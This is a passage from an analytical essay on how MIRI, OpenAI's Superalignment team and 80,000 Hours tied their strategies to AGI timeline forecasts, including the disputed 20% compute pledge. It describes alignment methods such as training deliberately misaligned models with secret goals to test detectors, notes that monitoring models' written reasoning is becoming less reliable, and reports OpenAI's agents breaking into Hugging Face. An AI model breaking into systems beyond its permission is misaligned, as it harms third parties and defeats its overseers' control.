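Another reader, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it had been overconfident then about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about the difficulty. He estimated about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment, and about a 50% chance of losing it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. That was more than enough for him to support something like a pause. So the policy MIRI chose doesn't depend on its extreme pessimism about research, although its decision to put research last may.

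Others were concerned about the effects of the announcement. One warned that if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose credibility and could not switch to other arguments. Another thought that MIRI's despair had demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. A third replied that he had found it demoralizing too, but that people should do what they think will work rather than pretend to believe in something else to keep up morale.

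### How MIRI has described the pivot since

In April 2024, MIRI repeated the central part of its explanation, that it had lost hope of solving alignment in time and gained some hope in international agreements. By December, it was putting more emphasis on the first reason. MIRI (2024) said that alignment work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that a catastrophe was extremely likely without a government effort to suspend frontier AI research. It said it was therefore focusing on policymakers and the public.

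In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI gave an even simpler account. It wrote that its main focus had been technical research from 2000 to about 2022, and that it had since turned to raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence. The appeal omits two things described in the January 2024 update: MIRI's founding goal of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and several years from about 2006 when it mainly built communities. It also omits the failure of the 2017 research and the surprise of finding that people would listen.

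Both parts have reappeared elsewhere. On an undated page about the organization, online in 2026, MIRI admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved before the companies succeed. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI wrote that it had warned of the danger for more than two decades but that the policy world had learned of it only recently. For a new advertising campaign, Bourgon argued instead that companies are racing to build superintelligence and that the public never agreed to the risks. In *rcc's Shortform*, the reader rcc (2026) quoted him and complained that the film never explains why superintelligence would cause extinction.

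None of these accounts attributes the pivot to a newly shortened forecast. MIRI could easily have cited one as a convenient justification, especially from 2025 onward, when forecasts of AGI within a few years were common. This omission is modest evidence that MIRI's original explanation was honest and that GPT-4's effect on the staff's timelines did not play a large part in the decision.

MIRI has been less consistent about the date of the pivot. In January 2024, it dated the shift to 2023. The 2025 appeal puts the end of its focus on research at about 2022, while MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) refers to "our strategy pivot in 2024". The 2022 date fits the years of searching, 2023 fits the decision to prioritize communication, and 2024 fits the published strategy. But someone who read only the 2025 appeal might conclude that MIRI turned to the public before ChatGPT changed the debate, and so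 rule out the cause that best explains why it chose policy.

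## OpenAI's four-year goal: did resources follow the stated deadline?

In 2023, while MIRI was giving up on alignment research as its main hope, OpenAI promised to put far more into it. On 5 July, its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced the Superalignment team. They set a four-year deadline for aligning superintelligence and pledged 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI explained its reasoning less fully than MIRI did, but its specific pledge meant that outsiders could later check whether resources followed the deadline.

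### The plan

At the time, developers aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI expected this method to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand.

Leike said he didn't know how to align superintelligence and doubted that anyone did. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe*, he proposes an easier problem, which is to align the next model, a little more capable than the current one. If people can solve that, then an AI system as capable as those people should be able to solve it too, and go on to align the model after that. The team therefore wanted to build an "automated alignment researcher" of roughly human ability, in four stages:

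1. Train the system on work that is hard for people to judge, with help from other AI. One model writes a program, for example, and another points out a bug, so a person only has to check whether the bug is real. The team also hoped to learn whether a model trained on easy problems behaves well on hard ones.
2. Check the result with methods kept out of the training, such as looking inside the network for signs of deception. A model trained to pass a check proves little by passing it.
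3. Deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks catch them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless secret goals, such as getting someone to say a certain catchphrase.
4. Hand alignment research over to the system, which would align a more capable successor, and repeat this until it reached superintelligence.

Leike hoped that AI would eventually do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. At 99%, the same staff could get through roughly 100 times as much work. He expected the team to have about 30 people by the end of 2023 and probably never more than a hundred. Millions of virtual researchers would do most of the work, and running them would take a great many processors. The 20% pledge was therefore essential to the plan, at least in its later stages.

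In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, suggested that an AI able to do original alignment research sounds dangerous, because it has to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI can go wrong. Filan asked what would be left for the team to solve if it could make such a system trustworthy. Leike answered that the system could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. He thought only experiments could show whether the useful abilities would arrive before the dangerous ones. If the dangerous abilities came first, extra computing power would not have made the deadline achievable.

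### Why four years

Leike told Filan that he wanted an ambitious goal that the team felt it could reach, and results early enough to be useful if AI progressed very quickly. Four years was supposed to be at least as long as the research needs (*R*) and no longer than the time until dangerous AI (*T*).

A few weeks later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin asked Leike, on behalf of a listener, whether he expected AGI in roughly four years. Leike didn't give a date. He said that nobody really knew how much time there was, that many people expected systems to become much more capable over the next few years, and that four years was "kind of a middle ground".

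The deadline for the four-year goal was July 2027. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive by December 2029, two and a half years later. Leike hoped to have the solution well before anyone needed it, so we should expect a gap. But a three-year or five-year goal would also have left one, so the forecast alone can't explain why OpenAI chose four years.

The deadline is also weak evidence of Leike's median forecast. He told Wiblin that humanity might get more time, but that he wanted to "win in the worlds where we don't get extra time". Someone who thinks like this could expect superintelligence around 2045 and still plan for 2027, because a late start would be fatal if it arrived early. Delaney's advice to plan around the 30th percentile rests on a similar idea.

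Leike gave another reason for haste when he told Filan that a "fast takeoff" was reasonably likely. AI might improve dramatically from week to week, as some game-playing systems had during training, which would leave little time between AGI and superintelligence to develop new methods. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the speed of progress as its reason for aiming at superintelligence, a harder target than AGI.

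The deadline could change with the pace of AI progress. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on aligning superintelligence. The schedule depended on someone training a model capable of the work in time. The team had tried GPT-4 and found that it wasn't smart enough to be much use. Leike said the project might take longer "for the best reasons" if AI progress slowed, since the problem would also be less urgent.

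For MIRI, faster AI progress meant only that there was less time for research. Leike was counting on more capable AI to do most of the research, so faster progress would shorten *T* but might also shorten *R*. Someone with his plan could therefore reasonably worry less about short timelines than MIRI did, provided that the alignment techniques were ready when the capable models arrived.

On this evidence, the date was partly derived from a forecast and partly chosen to focus effort. The possibility of superintelligence within the decade limited how late the deadline could be, and Leike picked an ambitious date inside that limit. Neither the date nor the 20% share of computing power came from an estimate of what it would take to align superintelligence. Leike told Filan that the share he chose had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still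 train leading models. He didn't know how much computing power the work would need, and thought it might be much less than the pledge or a lot more.

### How much of it was new

In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had two parts. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable current models, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that would arise only with future ones. After ChatGPT became a big product, improving its training took far more people than the alignment team had, and several other teams took over the practical work, probably with more than a hundred people between them. Leike told Filan that the Superalignment team was now "basically" doing what used to be scalable alignment.

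So the research direction had hardly changed. The team had about 20 people in July 2023, some of whom had come from elsewhere in the company. The deadline and the computing power were new, and so was the involvement of Sutskever, who made superintelligence alignment his main research focus. The computing power would have been by far the most expensive of these. Leike told Wiblin that the computing power would far more than triple OpenAI's investment in alignment.

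ChatGPT may explain the timing just as well as a forecast does. Its success left scalable alignment as a separate group, and that was a natural time to give the group a new name and mission. ChatGPT also drew machine-learning researchers to alignment. Leike said their interest had grown a lot in the previous six months, and the announcement was also a job advertisement for people who had never worked on alignment. A bold goal and a huge computing budget would help with recruitment on almost any timeline. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may also have shortened forecasts within OpenAI, in which case they would help explain both the forecasts and the timing, but Leike and Sutskever didn't report such a change.

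Leike had also become more hopeful about the research, telling Filan in 2023 that his optimism had grown significantly over the previous two years. When he helped develop training on human preferences in the 2010s, he thought the method probably wouldn't work that well in the time available, but it did. In a later experiment, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. Language models also turned out to have learned a good deal about human morality, which Leike would not have expected from AI trained only to win games.

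MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic over roughly the same period. A company that thought alignment would take another 30 years would be unlikely to set a four-year goal, even if it expected superintelligence within ten years. The goal depended both on Leike's belief that *R* was small and on his belief that *T* might be small.

OpenAI would almost certainly have had a team for this research without the forecast, because it already had one. The forecast more plausibly influenced the deadline and the size of the promised investment, so the team's budget is the best place to look for its effects.

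### What happened to the computing power

The team lasted ten months. In mid-May 2024, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work and reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's managers divided up computing power every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors between these reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

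Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. They may also have sympathized with the team, and six colleagues who talk to one another are not independent witnesses. But people close to the team would have been well placed to know whether managers granted its requests for processors, which is easier to establish than why somebody made a decision. Leike's public statement partly supports them, saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

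Still, it is unclear exactly what OpenAI had promised. The announcement offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate this share. The table shows three possible readings, assuming that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
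|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% in all, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

OpenAI clearly broke its promise if it meant 20% every year. But if it meant to provide most of the computing power at the end, a team that received 2% in its first year would have had no grounds for complaint. Kahn doesn't give the share the team actually received, so his report doesn't rule out the second reading. Late spending is plausible under Leike's plan, because most of the computing power would go to automated researchers, which the team didn't have yet. In July 2023, Leike said there was still a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the computing power wisely.

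Leike also told Wiblin that the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". Another group might scale up a method that Superalignment had developed. OpenAI could in principle have dissolved the team and still kept the pledge by giving the computing power to other groups working on the problem.

But these readings are generous to OpenAI. Its managers were turning down requests for computing power from the people best placed to judge how to use it, and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. If OpenAI had intended to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it could easily have told the team. Managers also need a definite number to set quarterly budgets, so the lack of one suggests that nobody had planned how to keep the promise.

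The pledge would also have become easier to keep over time. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including orders already placed, and Wiblin noted that amounts of computing power were growing every year. If OpenAI's supply had, hypothetically, tripled every year, the promised 20% would have fallen to about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. The pledge would have taken the largest share of OpenAI's computing power in the first year, and the team no longer existed by the end of that year.

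*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She reportedly said that Altman, the chief executive, had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. The testimony concerns Altman's honesty about a safety procedure rather than the computing pledge, and Murati now runs another AI company. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict in the company's favor doesn't settle whether it kept its promise to the team.

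### From budgets to beliefs

Leike and Sutskever set the deadline, but other executives controlled much of the computing power. The refusals are therefore evidence mainly about whether those executives believed in the deadline, not whether OpenAI as a whole did.

Suppose executives who intended to keep the pledge had a 20% chance of refusing most of the team's requests, perhaps because of a temporary shortage, while executives who saw the pledge mainly as a way to look serious had a 70% chance. The refusals would then favor the view that the executives mainly wanted to look serious by 3.5 to 1. The refusals are almost no evidence about Leike's timeline, because McGrew would presumably have turned down the same requests whether Leike privately expected superintelligence in 2028 or in 2045.

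Even the executives may have believed the forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence within the decade, and wants OpenAI to build it first, has a strong reason to use scarce processors to train the next model. The executives may instead have thought the team's approach was wrong. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that, according to Kahn, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. People with very short timelines can sincerely believe that alignment research works best this way.

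Office politics may also explain the team's shortage of processors. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share of processors. Five of them said the shortage got worse after these events, but one disagreed and said it had existed from the beginning.

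If the refusals began only in the winter, OpenAI may have made the pledge in good faith and lost interest when the pledge's main champion fell from favor. If they began in the summer, the quarrel can't explain them, and the company was not fully committed when it announced the pledge. Leike's phrase "over the past few months" fits the winter better, but he may have been describing only the worst period. Both accounts could also be partly right, if there was a shortage from the start that became severe after November.

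Leike's own conduct is better evidence of what he believed. His team kept asking for processors. He resigned and publicly criticized OpenAI at a time when departing staff could lose their shares under its exit agreements for doing so. Altman said the company had never enforced this and that he was embarrassed by it. Leike probably did think the research was urgent, but his conduct doesn't show that he had a particular date in mind. He might have been just as angry about a broken promise if he had expected superintelligence in 2045.

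He had foreseen this kind of conflict. In July 2023, he told Filan that one of his biggest worries was a company having a new system that was probably aligned but that some experts still doubted. The experts' checks would remain inconclusive while commercial pressure mounted, with the company losing a billion dollars for every week of delay. The conflict at OpenAI was over a smaller matter and came earlier, before there was any superintelligent system to release.

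We could learn more about the team's beliefs from dated documents than from the budget. A schedule from the summer of 2023 that matched computing needs to each stage of the plan would suggest that the team was really working toward 2027. So would signs that Leike dropped projects because they would have taken six years. The team's best-known result from this period, a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, doesn't help show whether the team was working toward that date. Its experiments address an early stage of the plan, but researchers without a deadline might have done them too.

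### The goal without the team

OpenAI continued to work on alignment after it dissolved the Superalignment team, but it seems to have spread the work across the company rather than give it to one successor team. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, reports that in February 2026 the company also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, moved its members to other groups, and made their leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI has said that much of its internal alignment work goes into scalable methods, so that alignment can keep up with capabilities, which is close to Superalignment's purpose. It has also given money to the Alignment Project, which funds independent research, and was still publishing new work on its *Alignment Research Blog* in 2026.

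OpenAI set new dates in October 2025, when Altman said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, predicted the same two dates. The goal and the prediction differ little here, because OpenAI is building the system itself and can make an early date more likely by spending more on it.

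In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the research organization, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

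Next to Leike's schedule, the new dates look like this:

| Date | Leike's plan in 2023 | OpenAI's goals in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know how to align an automated alignment researcher | |
| Mid-2026 | Mostly finish building it | |
| September 2026 | | Automated research intern (reached, by OpenAI's account) |
| July 2027 | Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | |
| March 2028 | | Automated AI researcher |

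If OpenAI keeps to its new schedule, it will have a full automated researcher eight months after the date by which Leike hoped to have finished using one. Leike had said that the project would take longer if capable models came later. But the new goals are for what AI will be able to do, whereas his deadline was for knowing how to make it trustworthy. In its September report, OpenAI set no date for solving alignment.

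OpenAI argues that automating AI research and automating alignment research go together, because an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Leike was more doubtful that the first would help the second. He told Wiblin that training a system to be good at machine-learning research wasn't Superalignment's job and wouldn't particularly help alignment, because other people would build such systems anyway. He saw the team's job as finding out whether anyone could trust the alignment research those systems produced. If he was right, only part of the large sums OpenAI now spends on automated research, perhaps a small part, counts toward the 2023 goal.

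The 2023 announcement said a solution would have to convince the machine-learning and safety communities that it worked. In December 2026, with seven months left, the goal looks very far from complete. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors with little human help. In an essay published the same day, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also warned that reading models' written reasoning, one of the main ways of checking on them, was becoming less reliable.

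OpenAI has sometimes given up computing power for safety since then. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It used most of the remaining experiments of that type on its newest model, Astra, to test safety and security improvements. In August, it restricted where researchers could run Astra. The number of processors assigned to that class of model fell by 59% the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when new controls free up computing power, people will put it to other uses.

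The Superalignment team had faced the same competition for processors without an emergency to justify its requests. OpenAI seems to have moved resources more quickly in response to an actual break-in than to the possibility of superintelligence within the decade. This is only one comparison, and the two-week pause required far fewer resources than the four-year pledge. But the difference fits the approach Altman and Brockman described in 2024, of finding problems in current models and responding to them.

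When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed its goal, Leike said the team would have to tell the public, because "we are accountable to that goal". Both people who set the goal have left OpenAI, and it isn't clear who there would make that announcement in July 2027.

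## 80,000 Hours: what happened when the forecast moved back?

Of the four organizations, only 80,000 Hours has cited a forecast as a reason for changing strategy and later lengthened that forecast in public. If the prospect of AGI by 2030 led the charity to narrow its work, a later forecast should at least have made someone there reconsider. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, but timelines lengthened only a little and soon shortened again, so this is weaker evidence against the forecast's influence than it seems.

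### What the charity gave up

When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its focus on AGI in March 2025, it stopped nearly all its research on careers unrelated to AI and told readers to expect no new articles on other subjects for the foreseeable future. It also planned to do less to build the effective altruism community.

In 2024 the podcast released 38 episodes on its main feed, about 12 of them on AI. The team now planned to raise AI's share from about a third to about 80% over the next two years.

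Other parts of the charity changed less. Old articles stayed online, and the job board still listed jobs outside AI, though staff would put less effort into finding jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate. Work on pandemics and nuclear weapons could continue where it affected how AI would go. 80,000 Hours went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, partly because the text was nearly ready. Its advisers had already been prioritizing people interested in AI.

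### The forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In a comment on Bowerman's announcement, Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours wrote that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. Another commenter objected that an AI could meet Metaculus's definition by passing some tests, imitating a person and assembling a complicated model car, without being able to replace a human worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI. He said he had cited it mainly to show how far his own and other people's timelines had moved, and that 80,000 Hours mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind internally.

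The announcement came when forecasts were unusually short. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI had presented the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the hope that skills learned on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would transfer to messier work. During 2025 it became clear that they mostly hadn't. The models got much better at coding, but they did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event.

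Analysts also concluded that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. That costs money every time someone asks a question, and there weren't enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. *AI 2027* had left out of its model how much harder it becomes to find improvements as AI advances. Including this added one to two years to its timelines.

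Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, recorded this explanation on 29 January 2026 and later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Over the previous two months, programmers had discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. In July, Wiblin (2026) estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about a year. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had grown extraordinarily fast, and Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.

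He also took back part of his January argument. The safety group Redwood Research had found that AI cost only about 3% as much as a human on one set of software tasks, even as the tasks grew longer. But he still saw reasons for doubt, especially AI's poor results on messy work. An AI running a café in Stockholm had reduced its bank balance from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

| Date | Forecast |
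|---|---|
| March 2022 | Metaculus median for AGI: 2056–2058 |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus median: July 2031 |
| March 2025 | Metaculus median: 2030 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus median: November 2033 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin's own timelines: about a year shorter than at the start of 2026 |

The Metaculus median moved about 27 years closer between March 2022 and March 2025, then moved back three or four years by January 2026. The first shift may have persuaded 80,000 Hours to specialize, but the second reversed only about an eighth of it. Testing whether 80,000 Hours would undo that decision would require the median to return to something like 2045.

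### The revised wording

80,000 Hours lengthened its own forecast too. Through January 2026, its strategy page described "AGI by 2030" as plausible. The revised page changed this to "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours says in a footnote that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible, but now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period more than a 50% probability.

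Very different forecasts fit this description. Someone who sees a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 and a further 40% chance in the five years after that has a median of about 2032 or 2033. If those chances are 10% and 15%, the median is well after 2035. The footnote therefore shows the direction of the change but not its size.

The rest of the argument stayed the same. 80,000 Hours kept its remark that the date was "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago", although the date had changed. The two versions don't conflict, since anyone who thinks AGI is plausible by 2030 must also think it plausible within ten years. But the new version gives a weaker reason than the original, and 80,000 Hours evidently thought it was enough.

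80,000 Hours deserves some credit for disclosing the new date in a footnote. An organization that had cited the forecast only for effect could have kept the old date or changed it without telling anyone. But the footnote doesn't explain why the strategy should still hold, which a reader who had taken the 2030 date seriously would most want to know.

80,000 Hours had also promised to revisit its priorities after 2025. The nearest thing to a published review is its strategy statement from May 2026, which keeps the focus on AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). It starts from the view that AI able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work is likely to exist by 2040, and possibly much sooner. According to a footnote, this date is deliberately conservative so that the document will stay valid for longer, and it isn't the charity's current forecast. The statement doesn't assess the goals for 2025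 or mention any discussion of the longer timelines, though the staff may well have had that discussion in private.

### Was either date early enough?

The simplest explanation is that a forecast of AGI in 2033 justifies specializing in AI almost as much as a forecast of 2030. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that two years would clearly be too little time to prepare society for AGI, and that ten years wouldn't be comfortable either. He made this argument after forecasts had lengthened, so on its own it could be an after-the-fact justification for the charity's existing plan.

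There was also a hint of this in March 2025, when Fenwick assured readers who doubted that AI would have a big impact "in the next few decades" that they could still use the charity's other material. He was contrasting 80,000 Hours with people who thought AGI was decades away, and someone who expected it in 2033 would have been on the charity's side. The 2040 date in the 2026 statement also suggests this. If 80,000 Hours chose that date so that it wouldn't have to keep rewriting its strategy, it presumably thinks the strategy makes sense even if AGI takes that long.

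An example with invented numbers shows how a forecast can cause a strategy and then lengthen without undoing it. Suppose a careers charity can either advise on many causes or specialize in AI. Advice on many causes is worth 4 points a year whatever happens. Advice on AI is worth 10 points if AGI arrives within ten years, and 2 points if it arrives later. If *p* is the probability of AGI within ten years, then

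value of specializing = 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

Specializing is better whenever this comes to more than 4, which means whenever *p* is above 25%.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within ten years | Specialize in AI | Advise on many causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before timelines shortened | 10% | 2.8 | 4 |
| At the pivot | 60% | 6.8 | 4 |
| After a small lengthening | 50% | 6.0 | 4 |
| After a large lengthening | 20% | 3.6 | 4 |

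The forecast caused this charity's pivot, because at 10% it would have kept advising on many causes. When its forecast falls from 60% to 50%, it should carry on as before. Only a fall below 25% gives it a reason to go back to its earlier work. An observer who saw only the move from 60% to 50% might wrongly conclude that the charity had never cared about the forecast.

Whether a later forecast calls for a change in strategy also depends on the period a charity's threshold covers. The Metaculus median was about six and a half years away at the start of 2025 and just under eight in late January 2026, so the chance of AGI within ten years was better than even on both dates. A charity with a probability threshold for AGI within ten years could have ignored the change, while one with a threshold for AGI by 2030 might have had to act on it. 80,000 Hours named 2030 in its announcement but never published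 a threshold of either kind.

A careers charity may even be more useful if AGI arrives slightly later. Someone who began three years of retraining in March 2025 would have about two years to work before 2030, but about five before 2033. A slightly later forecast might therefore have strengthened the case for 80,000 Hours' new strategy, and if it did, keeping the strategy was the right response.

### Was it too late to go back?

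Another possibility is that the longer forecast did weaken the case for specializing, but not by enough to justify the disruption of switching back. Suppose the invented charity loses 1 point each time it changes strategy. It would then specialize only if the probability rose above 37.5%, and go back only if it fell below 12.5%. Between those figures, it would keep its current strategy. With the same 20% forecast, a charity that had already specialized would stay specialized, while a similar charity that had never specialized would go on advising on many causes.

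80,000 Hours had invested in its new direction. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports that it had reached 50 staff, doubled its video team, hired two new podcast hosts and recruited three writer-researchers for the website. The career guide, due in bookshops in May 2026, had two new chapters on AI.

Much of this would have been useful under the old strategy too. Fifteen of the 50 staff worked in operations, and video producers can cover other causes, such as malaria. The old articles were still online, and most of the career guide applies to any cause. Trust and habits would have been harder to restore. In March 2025, a university group organizer commented that the group would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice and would need to find another adviser. People who had joined the charity to work on AI might also have left.

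The difficulty of switching back can explain why 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, but not why it planned to expand. In May 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight openings and described plans to grow significantly that year. A charity that had lost faith in its strategy but couldn't easily leave it would probably have hired more cautiously. But timelines were getting shorter again by May, so the hiring doesn't show what the charity would have done if they had kept lengthening.

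### Had the charity already decided?

The third explanation is that 80,000 Hours would have focused on AI whatever the forecast. In the invented example, this would be true if advice on AI were worth 5 points even when AGI came late. Specializing would then be worth more than 4 points however unlikely early AGI was.

Several people described the pivot as a continuation of what 80,000 Hours was already doing. When a reader asked whether another organization could take over the non-AI work, Fenwick replied under Bowerman's post that there was no separate part to hand over, because the new approach was "the continuation of the direction 80k has been going for many years". Another commenter had the impression that the staff had increasingly wanted to concentrate on AI for some time. One commenter on *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a post that complained about the lack of warning,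 called the change less a pivot than a codification of something long true. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours itself wrote of "focusing harder" on its top cause.

The charity has had AI at the top of its list since 2016, which explains why it chose AI but not why it narrowed its work in 2025. In 2024, two thirds of its podcast episodes were still about other subjects, so something more recent must have made the staff willing to give those subjects up.

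Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, wrote in March 2025 that the charity had been talking about the change for more than a year. Her account is secondhand, since she hadn't taken part in the decision. If she was right, the discussion began by early 2024, at least six months before the first reasoning model came out. In that case, the burst of optimism that followed those models and faded in late 2025 can't have started the discussion, although it may have sped up the decision. The much larger fall in timelines since 2022 could have started it, as could Bowerman, who became chief executive in January 2024.

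The announcement contains some direct evidence that timelines influenced the change. In it, 80,000 Hours thanked people in the effective altruism movement who had pressed it to check whether its plans matched its beliefs about when AGI would arrive. These people were evidently using the forecast to argue for a change before the charity made one.

Readers asked why 80,000 Hours hadn't set up a separate organization for AI and left the existing one unchanged. Arden Koehler, who also works there, answered that this would have taken a lot of time and that the shift felt urgent. But she gave more weight to the argument that a charity without a fixed cause should prioritize whichever problem it thinks is most pressing.

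Its choice of audience is more ambiguous. Koehler hoped the new focus would attract older readers, who can often contribute sooner. The charity had also restarted its headhunting service, which introduces candidates directly to employers. But according to the 2026 strategy statement, the website is aimed mostly at the younger end of an audience aged 18 to 45.

80,000 Hours' old ranking probably determined the direction of its pivot. The shortening of timelines since 2022 probably affected when it pivoted and how much other work it was prepared to drop, though a new chief executive might have done much the same with a longer forecast. The swings in forecasts during 2025 and 2026 seem to have changed little except the charity's wording.

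### The promise a reader asked for

One reader anticipated this difficulty and suggested that, since the new focus stemmed from short timelines, 80,000 Hours should publicly commit to returning to its broader work if those timelines turned out to be wrong. For example, it would leave what the reader called "emergency AGI response mode" if annual investment in AI fell below a stated number of billions of dollars, or if models had not passed a stated benchmark by 2030. The commitment was meant to reassure people who worked on other causes that AI wouldn't dominate the movement permanently.

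80,000 Hours had set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and planned to identify signs that its strategy was failing, such as new information about the likely path of AI. Another reader asked when it would identify these signs and whether it would publish them. The 2026 statement gives only the general condition that the strategy would change if the charity no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. It does not give a date or probability that would lead to that conclusion.

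In their replies to critics, the staff accepted that they might be wrong. Fenwick wrote that they would check whether events matched their expectations. Koehler admitted that the charity's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly, but thought she would still feel good about having stated its uncertain views openly. Elsewhere, she described work on AGI as the charity's current proxy for doing good, which leaves room for a different one later. These answers seem sincere, but they don't give an outsider a way to tell whether a three-year delay should have mattered.

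80,000 Hours could have made it easier to tell how much the forecast mattered by committing in March 2025 to review its strategy if the Metaculus median passed a specific year. If it had chosen 2040, carrying on in January 2026 would have been consistent with that commitment. The median would have passed a 2032 threshold within ten months, and carrying on without a review would then have been strong evidence that the forecast wasn't very important. If the staff had found that no date would change their minds, they would have learned that they had other reasons for the strategy.

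The 2032 version also shows the danger of a sensitive trigger. It would have been met during the winter, just before forecasts shortened again, and automatically returning to the old strategy would have been a serious mistake. A better promise would require the median to stay beyond the date for a full year, and would commit the charity to publishing a review instead of reversing its strategy. The reader's own triggers were less sensitive because they relied on events instead of opinions. Wiblin estimated that the industry was spending about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so a trigger based on a collapse in investment would not have been met.

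One reason a charity might avoid such a promise is that specialists may hesitate to join if a change in an online forecast could end their project. 80,000 Hours could still make one, and its staff would choose the threshold while timelines are short, before they know whether the next change in the forecast will reach it.

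## Who gains from saying that timelines are short?

A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether 80,000 Hours' forecast mattered. Jessica Taylor led MIRI's machine-learning agenda until she left in 2017. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", she argued that people who say AGI is near often give outsiders nothing to check, and tend to gain from saying it. The essay doesn't discuss changes of strategy, but if she was right, an organization that cites short timelines in an announcement has told us very little about why it acted.

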